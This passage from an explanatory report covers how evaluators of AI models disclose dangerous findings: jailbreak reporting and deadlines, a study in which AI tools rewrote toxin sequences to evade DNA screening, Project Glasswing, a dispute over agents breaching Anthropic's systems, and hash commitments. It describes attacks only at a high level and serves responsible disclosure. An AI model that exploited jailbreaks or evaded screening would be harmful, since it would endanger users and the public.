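| The other 149 questions | Only the developer, evaluators and security officials who need them, with occasional sharing in a trusted network | Controlled access |
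| The prompts and tools that raised the score | Trusted networks, with the hours spent made public | Public with redactions, and controlled access to the full version |
| The jailbreak | The developer and others who have to act, until there is a fix or the time limit passes | Delayed release, with an announcement now |

The schemes differ most over the questions and the jailbreak. Navaie would let a vetted researcher with no connection to the developer examine all 150 questions, while the Forum would normally withhold most of them from that researcher. Navaie would also have the evaluator announce immediately that a jailbreak exists. To get full marks for transparency under Navaie's code, researchers who withhold anything must list it, justify the decision, explain how others can get access, and state when they will reconsider. The Forum doesn't ask evaluators to tell the public that they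 have withheld something.

Both schemes let evaluators withhold material for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Under the Forum's tiers, an outsider who notices that the question set is missing can't tell which reason applies. This list would also help with this, because a written justification at least commits the evaluator to one explanation that others can challenge.

Announcing a jailbreak before there is a fix also carries a risk. An attacker who knows that a particular chatbot can be jailbroken has a good reason to look for the method, and, as Madhavapeddy found with software, a rough hint can be enough to find it. The evaluator could reduce this risk by announcing the jailbreak without naming the model, which is close to what the Forum allows within trusted networks, but the chatbot's customers would then not know the warning applied to them.

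### When the result decides who sees it

A publication rule that depends on the results can distort the public record. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous ability, and publish reports on 90% of the harmless models but only 10% of the dangerous ones. The public sees 72 reassuring reports and 2 alarming ones. A reader relying on these reports would conclude that about 3% of models are dangerous, when the true figure is 20%.

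An attacker can learn more from the same policy. Of the 26 models without a report, 18 (69%) are dangerous. Anyone who knows that evaluators tested a model but can't find a report on it has good reason to suspect that it failed. The policy therefore misleads the public about the overall risk and gives attackers a short list of models to try.

Under the Forum's proposal, when a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may keep most of the evidence private but still publish the overall level of risk, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. The public then hears about dangerous models as well as safe ones. But it gets much less evidence about the dangerous ones, so outside researchers can check reassuring findings far more thoroughly than alarming ones.

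Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum argue that evaluators should disclose more information of every kind when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which the Forum calls an "inability safety claim". Details of a test that the model failed are less likely to help an attacker, at least with that model. Outsiders also have more reason to check such a claim, because a dangerous model could go on sale with a clean report if the evaluators elicited its abilities badly or chose questions that measured the wrong thing.

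This is a good rule for reassuring claims, but it isn't enough. If reports are detailed when a model passes and brief when it fails, readers can infer the result from the length. Alarming claims need checking too, since a company that says its new model is too powerful to describe in full may be advertising it, as Lipton suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. And some test material, such as a grading guide, is dangerous even when the model can't do the task being tested.

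Evaluators could decide before the test what the public report will contain, and include the same items whatever the result. MLCommons does something similar for its weapons category. It publishes no individual model's result, so a missing result doesn't identify a weak model. The drawback is that evaluators would have to omit anything too dangerous to publish after an alarming result, even when the actual result is reassuring. They could give that material to vetted reviewers instead, and record the arrangement in their pre-registration.

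### A restricted set of virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example of a restricted question set because many developers report their scores on it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, made it with the Center for AI Safety and other partners. Fifty-seven expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each question describes a practical laboratory problem, often with an image. The makers left out openly hazardous material but chose methods that could serve both medicine and weapons.

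The public gets the scores and a description of the test. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only some of the questions. It was the second model to beat every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

AI developers can get the questions themselves. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, which says that the major laboratories share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum normally places private question sets in its most restricted tier, but a footnote allows evaluators to share them through a trusted network. SecureBio also keeps three later tests private, which cover molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and very rare expert knowledge. *2025 in Review*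 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio has licensed its evaluations to several leading developers.

This arrangement keeps the questions from most people who might misuse them, but the companies that train the models can still see them, so the public has to trust those companies to keep the questions out of their training data. The licences also make SecureBio partly dependent on money from companies whose models it judges. The income pays for tests that might not otherwise exist, but readers should know about it.

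Outsiders can learn more from a restricted benchmark than from most other biological evaluations. Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It considered them the only evaluations with published results that outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers usually provide example questions. With a human trial or a red-teaming exercise, readers often don't know enough about the tasks to say what success would mean.

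Readers need the results for each question to calculate properly how much uncertainty comes from a test's limited number of questions. With only the overall score, they can calculate just an upper limit. SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 result as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after at least ten runs. That range is too narrow to include the uncertainty from having only 322 questions. If those questions represent a much larger pool of possible laboratory problems, the margin could be as much as 5 points either way.

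Outsiders can't be sure how many questions the test has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the full test as having 279 questions, not 322. Beam answered only 107 of them because its developers left out the 172 that need images. SecureBio may have removed some questions, or Beam's developers may have had a different version. The version can matter a great deal, since o3 scored very differently on two forms of this test. A developer could prevent some of this confusion by publishing a version number with each score.

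Publishing a few examples helps readers understand a test but doesn't let them check its quality. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, includes two public examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations. If a tenth of those evaluations were faulty, two chosen at random would both be sound about 81% of the time. Test developers rarely choose examples at random, so the published ones usually reveal even less about faults in the rest.

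### The DNA-screening study

Sometimes the people who can fix a problem are not the ones who built the AI, as in a study led by Microsoft. Biologists who want to make a protein usually order its DNA from a specialist company, which screens the order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used freely available AI tools to rewrite the sequence of a well-known toxin. They wanted versions that would probably keep its shape, and perhaps its effect, but look unfamiliar to the screening software.

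They took thousands of these versions to two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose software failed to flag them. In an interview published by Microsoft Research, Horvitz said the team also quietly showed the work to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using computer security's term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

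The researchers then organised a response modelled on the emergency teams that deal with software flaws. They extended the study to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses, and generated roughly 70,000 rewritten versions. They worked only on computers, using predicted shapes to estimate which versions were most likely to work. Four DNA companies took part in testing and improving the screening software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. Some of the programs had caught almost none of the most plausible versions before the changes, but the updated programs caught many more.

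| Date | Who learned of the problem |
|---|---|
| October 2023 onwards | Two DNA companies and a few trusted contacts, then the team working on a fix |
| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in 10 countries |
| December 2024 | The public, through an early version of the paper with many details removed |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science*, with the most sensitive data under controlled access |

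Telling the DNA companies first worked well, largely because they shared an interest in fixing the problem, had an organisation through which to reach one another, and had software they could update. Wittmann said the major screening programs had a first fix within a week or two. The broader effort took longer, and Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work before the companies received the final version.

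The researchers then spent far longer deciding what to publish, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. Some experts told them never to share such information, while others said nobody could build defences without it. When the team submitted a paper without the sensitive details, the journal's reviewers asked to see some of them. By the time the paper came out, the AI tools in it were two years old, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience wanted someone to repeat the study every six months.

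Their solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may see it. The researchers asked how much each item would help an attacker who could already download the same AI tools. On that basis they divided the material into three levels:

- the rewritten sequences;
- the sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught;
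- the code that produced them.

IBBIS intends to approve most applicants who belong to a recognised institution or can explain why they don't, provided they have a reason for wanting the data. It gives anyone it rejects a list of reasons and a chance to respond. This is much more open than a trusted network that doesn't publish how to join. The material also remains useful for science, because a researcher who doubts the findings can apply for the data behind them.

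The gatekeeper is not completely independent, because Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS, co-wrote the paper. The researchers also want the arrangement to last forever, which depends on IBBIS, a non-profit, surviving and having money for reviews. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) again left their supplementary data with IBBIS for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which found that the improved software performed well on a harder test. The number of applicants, the number IBBIS has refused, and whether anyone has used the data to find a mistake would be better measures of the arrangement's success than its reuse.

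An evaluator who finds something dangerous about a language model could control access to the details, as in the DNA case, more easily than they could get the problem fixed quickly. The DNA companies could update their software to catch the rewritten sequences without changing the AI tools that produced them, but fixing a jailbreak may require changing the model itself.

### Sharing among government institutes

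Governments also need findings from other countries, because people in most countries can use the same models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes institutes from the United States and Britain, which are home to leading developers, and from countries such as Kenya and Australia, which have much less direct access to unreleased models. The members agreed at their first meeting in 2024 to share research and test results "as appropriate".

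Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the institutes ask whether a piece of information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should normally keep it from the full Network, though they might still give it to a close ally. They should judge unclear cases one at a time.

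| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results for models already on sale |
| Don't share with the whole Network | Results for models not yet released, access to those models, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers |

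A test result can become less sensitive once a company releases its model. Before the launch, a leak could help the company's competitors, and the company might respond by giving the institute that ran the test less access next time. Institutes would therefore be least willing to share results before the launch, even though other governments would benefit most from a warning then, while they still had time to prepare.

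The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each of ten members had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An institute could reduce this risk by sending the full result only to countries that have a particular use for it and a short warning to the rest.

Sharing also benefits the institutes that already have access. They have limited staff, and foreign colleagues with the same methods could take on some of the work. Companies would face fewer conflicting demands if governments agreed on how to test models. But Thurnherr warns that institutes which share too much may all come to rely on the same methods. If every country uses a test that misses a danger, nobody is likely to notice.

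The Network's published work has mostly concerned the less sensitive categories. The report on its first joint test, published by Singapore AISI, focused on what members had learned about testing methods rather than on the model's results. Members did publish the results of their third exercise, on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that by July 2026 they had also completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*. None of this work required a member to reveal what it knew about an unreleased model.

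National interests may also limit what members share. NIST (2026) announced in February that CAISI, the American institute, would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and to promote good measurement. These aims can coincide, for instance when American companies want one set of tests instead of many, but they conflict when a result would reveal how far ahead an American model is or where it is weak.

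Much of this caution arises because institutes often depend on companies' goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might voluntarily brief a government on early red-teaming findings, informally and within limits both sides agree. A developer is unlikely to be frank if it expects nine other governments to read the notes. Thurnherr recognises that the balance of risks would change if American and British law gave the institutes more power to demand information. The institutes could then risk annoying the companies, although a leak would be just as dangerous.

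## Telling the developer first and publishing later

An evaluator who reports a jailbreak to a developer in confidence must decide how long to wait before publishing it. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Several groups have proposed versions of this for AI models, and one has created a reporting form, but little of this is established practice yet.

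### Why there is a deadline

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally sends the vendor a description and a way to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a fix and distributes it. The researcher then publishes, so that users know why they should install the fix. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* gives 90 days as the typical limit, after which the researcher can publish even if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw.

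The vendor pays for the fix, but its customers bear much of the risk if the flaw isn't fixed. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep asking for another month, and the researcher could never warn anyone without breaking the agreement. But a deadline only puts pressure on vendors if researchers sometimes enforce it, and publishing a flaw before a fix is ready can hurt users. Google and Microsoft argued over this in 2015, after Google kept rigidly to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

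Newer policies are more flexible. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to find flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI set out its approach in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day limit for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish flaws reported later after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they aren't, or when a fix comes out, if that is sooner. A vendor that is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to seven days. If the vendor doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator and will publish at the deadline. It generally waits another 30 days after a fix before giving full technical details, because many users are slow to update.

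Finders can miss their own deadlines too. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted ten flaws that Anthropic had not disclosed by its own 90-day limit, and 168 more that would reach the limit within a month. Some of these may have had extensions.

Anthropic allows itself more time when the flaw is its own. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, asks researchers not to publish until Anthropic has confirmed in writing that they may. The rule sets no deadline, though it also refers researchers to the general guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty. A flaw in a model may well take longer to fix than a software bug, which justifies a longer deadline but not the lack of one.

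### A reporting system for AI flaws

The most complete proposal for AI is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025). Its 34 authors include security researchers, lawyers and staff of AI companies. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They explain that many researchers who find a flaw report it to nobody, or to only one of the developers it affects.

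Suppose an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from three companies. Under the proposal, the researcher fills in a standard flaw report with the systems involved, the times of the tests, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and the policies it violates. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the report should also include how often the attack works, such as 31 of 50 attempts, which is much more informative than a screenshot of one success.

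The researcher must also have followed the developer's rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do. In return, the developer offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke those rules. Without that promise, the developer could treat ordinary testing as a breach of terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection.

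A company that offers a safe harbour can give up its own right to sue, but it can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the researcher reaches during testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws and excludes anyone who lives in a country under US sanctions. A researcher who isn't sure whether a test is legal would still need a lawyer.

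Finally, the researcher would send the report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to all three developers and to others who may need to act, such as companies that have built the chatbots into their products. The center would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports and to extend their bounties, which often cover only security bugs, to safety failures.

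The center would be the hardest part to create. It would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so it would need excellent security, and developers would have to accept its decisions about when to publish. Software security has bodies that do similar work, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and some have begun to take reports about AI.

### What FLARE-AI has built

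Some of the same people have since built the reporting form, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems existed.

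FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends there, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case, with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

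There is little evidence so far of the form's effects. Longpre and colleagues have put a demonstration online, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained of ambiguous terms and of questions with no "unknown" option, and the team fixed these problems. This suggests that people can use the form, but the team leaves it to future research to find out whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

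FLARE-AI does only part of what the proposed center would do. It gets a report to the right people, but it doesn't store reports by default, and the reporter decides who receives them. No one is responsible for setting a common delay, so if the three developers in the example asked for 30, 90 and 180 days, the researcher would have to negotiate with each of them.

Developers could also warn one another directly. Anthropic called for this in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass on the reports they receive from outsiders, even when a competitor's model could have the same flaw.

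### Reporting dangerous abilities to government

Some evaluation results need a response from people who don't work in AI. If a new model can break into power stations, its developer can restrict access to the model, but someone also has to secure the power stations. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a process for handling such results. A "dual-use" capability is one that can help attackers or defenders.

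The proposal assigns three roles. Finders, such as developers and outside evaluators, discover the ability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, collects their reports and decides which matter. Defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and DNA-synthesis firms, then act on them. In one scenario, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency responsible for cyber defence. After CISA checks the result, government and industry can use the same ability to find and fix weaknesses before anyone else gets a comparable model.

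A coordinator would help because a developer may not know which agency deals with a given danger. For newer risks, such as deception by AI systems, there may be no clearly responsible agency. Under the proposal, Congress would also strengthen reporting requirements, because developers have several reasons not to volunteer bad news. The proposal built on a 2023 executive order that required some reporting, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

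*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending the reports to more people. Governments would receive everything, including commercially sensitive details of how developers train their models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive any. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it leaves out developers that refuse, and their models may have the same dangerous abilities. It would be safer to warn even those developers about serious dangers.

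A publication deadline is harder to set for a dangerous ability than for a flaw, because the developer has no mistake to correct within 90 days and defenders may need years to prepare. But if the government can keep the report secret indefinitely, the public can't know whether anyone is acting on it. Governments might also want the ability for themselves. The 2024 proposal recognises that other countries could fear this, and suggests that the United States credibly signal that it won't turn the ability into a weapon.

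### Where AI models differ from software

Anthropic's software policy allows publication once a patch is out. It can be hard to tell whether a jailbreak has been patched, because a reworded version may still work and the original may still succeed occasionally. If the researcher tries the attack 20 more times after the fix and it always fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, an attacker who can keep retrying would still get through. The researcher and the developer would need to agree in advance on what counts as fixed, much as an evaluator registers a threshold, and then test the fix on new versions of the attack.

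The deadline is harder to set when several developers share a flaw. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of fixing their model within 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Publishing on day 90 would usually expose the customers of at least one company. Waiting for the slowest would let one careless developer keep everyone else's users uninformed. The coordinator could publish a general warning on time and hold back the attack method for longer, though AI agents that can reconstruct an attack from a hint have made this less safe.

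Delaying publication does not lead to a complete fix for open-weight models. According to the 2024 proposal, defenders have time to respond only if attackers don't know about the ability or don't have access to a model with it. Releasing the weights gives attackers access, and they may eventually learn about the ability. A private report is therefore most useful before the release. Afterwards, the people to tell are those who can put up defences outside the model, as the DNA companies did with their screening software.

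People also disagree about what counts as a flaw in an AI system, whereas a program that lets a stranger read private files is plainly broken. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Developers write the explicit policies, so without the word "implicit" they could word a policy so that a failure didn't count as a flaw. But the word also leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Gringras would presumably report a model that withholds from patients the advice it gives doctors, while the developer might regard this as a safeguard. The FLARE-AI team accepts every kind of report for this reason and admits that its categories reflect particular views about acceptable behaviour. Accepting every report avoids missing real problems but gives developers more to sort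 through.

### How long to wait

The longer an evaluator waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. As an illustration, suppose that others find it independently at a constant rate *r* of 0.1 discoveries a month, or roughly 10% a month. The chance that at least one other person has it after *t* months is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

If other people find a flaw at a constant rate of 0.1 per month, the chance that someone else has found it is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, after three months and about 70% after twelve. Nobody knows the real rate for AI flaws, and it surely differs between a clumsy jailbreak and a subtle one.

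AI that is good at finding flaws raises the rate. On CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, language models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, the security specialist Alex Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that within about six months open-weight models would match the leading models at finding vulnerabilities. Criminals could then run them without a company watching. The table shows how higher rates would change the illustration.

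| Average discoveries by others | Chance after 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a month | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.5 a month | 39% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 1 a month | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |

In this formula, the chance depends only on the rate multiplied by the time. If the rate triples, cutting the delay from 90 days to 30 brings the chance back to 26%. On this reasoning, Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws would offset a threefold increase in the rediscovery rate.

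Even so, a shorter deadline isn't always better, because publication reveals the flaw to everyone. If a fix takes 60 days regardless of the deadline, a 30-day limit lets attackers read about the flaw for a month before the fix arrives. With a 90-day limit, the chance that someone else finds the flaw before the fix is 18% at the lowest rate in the table and 86% at the highest, and some of those finders will be honest. Waiting is still safer for users who can't protect themselves. A shorter deadline helps if it makes the developer work faster, or if users who hear about the flaw can respond, such as by switching off a feature or adding a filter.

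AI might also speed up fixing flaws, but so far it seems to have helped more with finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are a small sample.

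### The backlog of reported flaws

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows what happens when software flaws are found faster than they can be fixed. Anthropic gave partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It reports some of the findings to open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and publishes running totals.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
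|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same review | 3,225 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 629 (about 12%) had a known fix, according to Anthropic's totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a lower count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 that maintainers had been told about but that were not marked as fixed. The ledger's count may be lower partly because it reveals a flaw's details only when the disclosure period ends.

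Both figures probably make the situation look worse than it is. More than 60% of the ledger's entries first appeared there in the eight weeks before the count, so many maintainers may still have been within their 90 days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Anthropic gives a much higher rate of true findings, 94.2%, but that rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix.

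Still, the backlog shows that a deadline can't make overworked people fix thousands of flaws. Anthropic says it is limited by the number of people available to check the findings, and it now lets maintainers ask for unchecked reports and sort through them themselves. Unreported findings are a separate worry, because the 90 days start only when the maintainer gets the report. A flaw can wait in Anthropic's queue with no deadline while the chance that someone else will find it keeps growing.

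Others appear to be finding the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity had warned that this would happen if findings sat too long. But Anthropic's own models may have found some of the flaws twice, and a clean-up of the ledger could explain part of the jump. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But private reporting may have worked, with most of the flaws having fixes before attackers learned of them.

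An AI developer that invited safety reports from everyone could soon have the same problem. Language models can produce jailbreaks and flaw reports as easily as they find bugs, and someone has to reproduce each report. The success rate in a standard report would help the developer decide which to look at first. It would also be worth copying Anthropic's policy of agreeing on a manageable pace with each software project before sending it large numbers of findings.

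### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a researcher followed the rules. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools. It used AI agents to reach some of Anthropic's internal business systems under Anthropic's bug bounty. The target was office software rather than a model, but the case tested the same arrangements of rules, reports and trust that apply when outsiders test models.

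*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a route into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral said in a draft report seen by the *Washington Post* that its agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said the researchers had first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed, and that they had not reached customers' conversations with its models.

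The two companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained that Cathedral did not fully follow the bounty rules, did not truthfully report everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerated what the intrusion meant for national security. Anthropic added that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice for security research and accessed as little data as possible. It said the findings revealed a serious gap between what attackers can now do and how well American companies defend their most sensitive technology.

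Stamos, who reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation, thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though he considered the risk common. His assessment supports Cathedral on the importance of the finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules, since a researcher can discover something important and still take more data than necessary or leave things out of the report.

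Each company had something to gain from its own version of events. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic had reason to play down an embarrassing breach. Anthropic also wrote the rules it accuses Cathedral of breaking. Under the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel propose, evidence of a violation would remove the researcher's legal protection, so it matters a great deal who judges that evidence. If the company decides alone, researchers may hesitate to report anything embarrassing. An outside coordinator could compare Anthropic's access logs with the records of Cathedral's agents without publishing the salaries and messages the agents found.

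## Checking claims when the evidence is withheld

Readers had to judge the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic without the logs that might have settled it. Readers of safety evaluations are often in the same position, because pre-registration and staged release conflict. Evaluators who pre-register are expected to show their plan and report every result, but staged release involves holding back some of both. If evaluators withhold the tasks, the scoring guide or the successful attacks, readers can't check whether they followed the plan.

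Evaluators who withhold evidence can still give readers some assurance by depositing the full plan with a third party, publishing a hash of it, or letting an outsider read everything and report whether the withheld parts matter.

### Lodging a sealed plan

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can help novices grow a dangerous virus. Before getting access to the model, the evaluator sends the whole plan, including the tasks and scoring guide, to a government institute, which records the date. After the test, the evaluator sends the full results, and the institute compares them with the plan. The institute then publishes a short statement that the plan arrived before the evaluator had access to the model, and that the final report follows the plan except in two respects. It describes these as fully as it safely can.

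The public learns from this that the plan came first and that the evaluator didn't switch analyses. The institute would also know if the evaluator lodged a plan and never sent results, but this helps the public only if the institute can disclose it. Otherwise a developer could lodge ten plans and report only the three tests that went well. The agreement should at least let the institute publish how many plans it holds and how many have results.

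Sealed registration has two drawbacks. The institute would hold weapons tasks from many evaluators, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. The public would also have to trust the institute's honesty and its ability to recognise when a change to the plan matters.

### Committing to a text without showing it

An evaluator can prove the date of a secret plan without trusting anyone to keep it. The evaluator computes

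c = H(r, m)

where *m* is the document, *r* is a long random string and H is a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-3. The evaluator publishes *c* before the test and keeps *r* and *m* secret. Later the evaluator publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches *c*, the evaluator had that exact document when *c* came out. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Some of the researchers described earlier used hashes to lock plans that readers could see, whereas here the plan stays secret until the evaluator reveals it.

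The method works because nobody can reconstruct the document from *c* and the evaluator can't find two documents with the same hash. Otherwise, the evaluator might prepare a strict plan and a lenient plan with the same hash, then reveal whichever suited the results. With the shortest standard version of SHA-3, finding such a pair would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make.

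The random string *r* stops people from guessing the committed text. Suppose the evaluator commits to a one-line forecast of a model's refusal rate, given as a whole-number percentage. There are only 101 possible forecasts, so without *r* anyone could quickly hash them all to find the match. If *r* is 256 random bits, they would have to try each forecast with 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The evaluator has to store *r* carefully, because without it they can't prove what they committed to.

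A matching hash proves only that a text existed by the time the hash was published. The hash will still match if the text is false or leaves out the most worrying test.

A company can also cheat by making too many commitments. Suppose it wants to look good at predicting its next model's behaviour, and picks five yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers. The company commits to each set separately and posts the hashes across different websites and accounts. Once the answers are known, it reveals only the correct set. The forecast looks impressive because someone guessing at random would have had a 3% chance of getting all five right. The random strings help the company by making the 32 hashes look unrelated.

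Readers can catch this only if they know how many commitments the company made. If it had openly made eight different forecasts, readers would know that it had an 8 in 32, or 25%, chance of getting one exactly right by guessing. The same trick works with analysis plans, because a researcher can secretly commit to twenty and then reveal only the one that happened to find an effect. Evaluators should therefore name in advance the one place where they will post commitments, and readers should give no credit for any that appear elsewhere. Evaluators should also eventually reveal every commitment or explain why not.

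An evaluator can also hash each part of a plan separately, with its own random string. This would let the evaluator of the virus test reveal the danger threshold and the analysis while keeping the tasks secret permanently.

### Anthropic's hashes for unpublished flaws

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that the company's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so the researchers could describe most of them only vaguely, which they recognised made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with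 the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledge in a footnote that the files "could be empty", because the hashes do not show what the files contain.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws is built from such hashes and had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic writes a structured record of each flaw, with the affected project, the location in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce it, and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates it. It then publishes a hash of the whole record. When the disclosure period ends, it releases the record so that anyone can check it against the hash.

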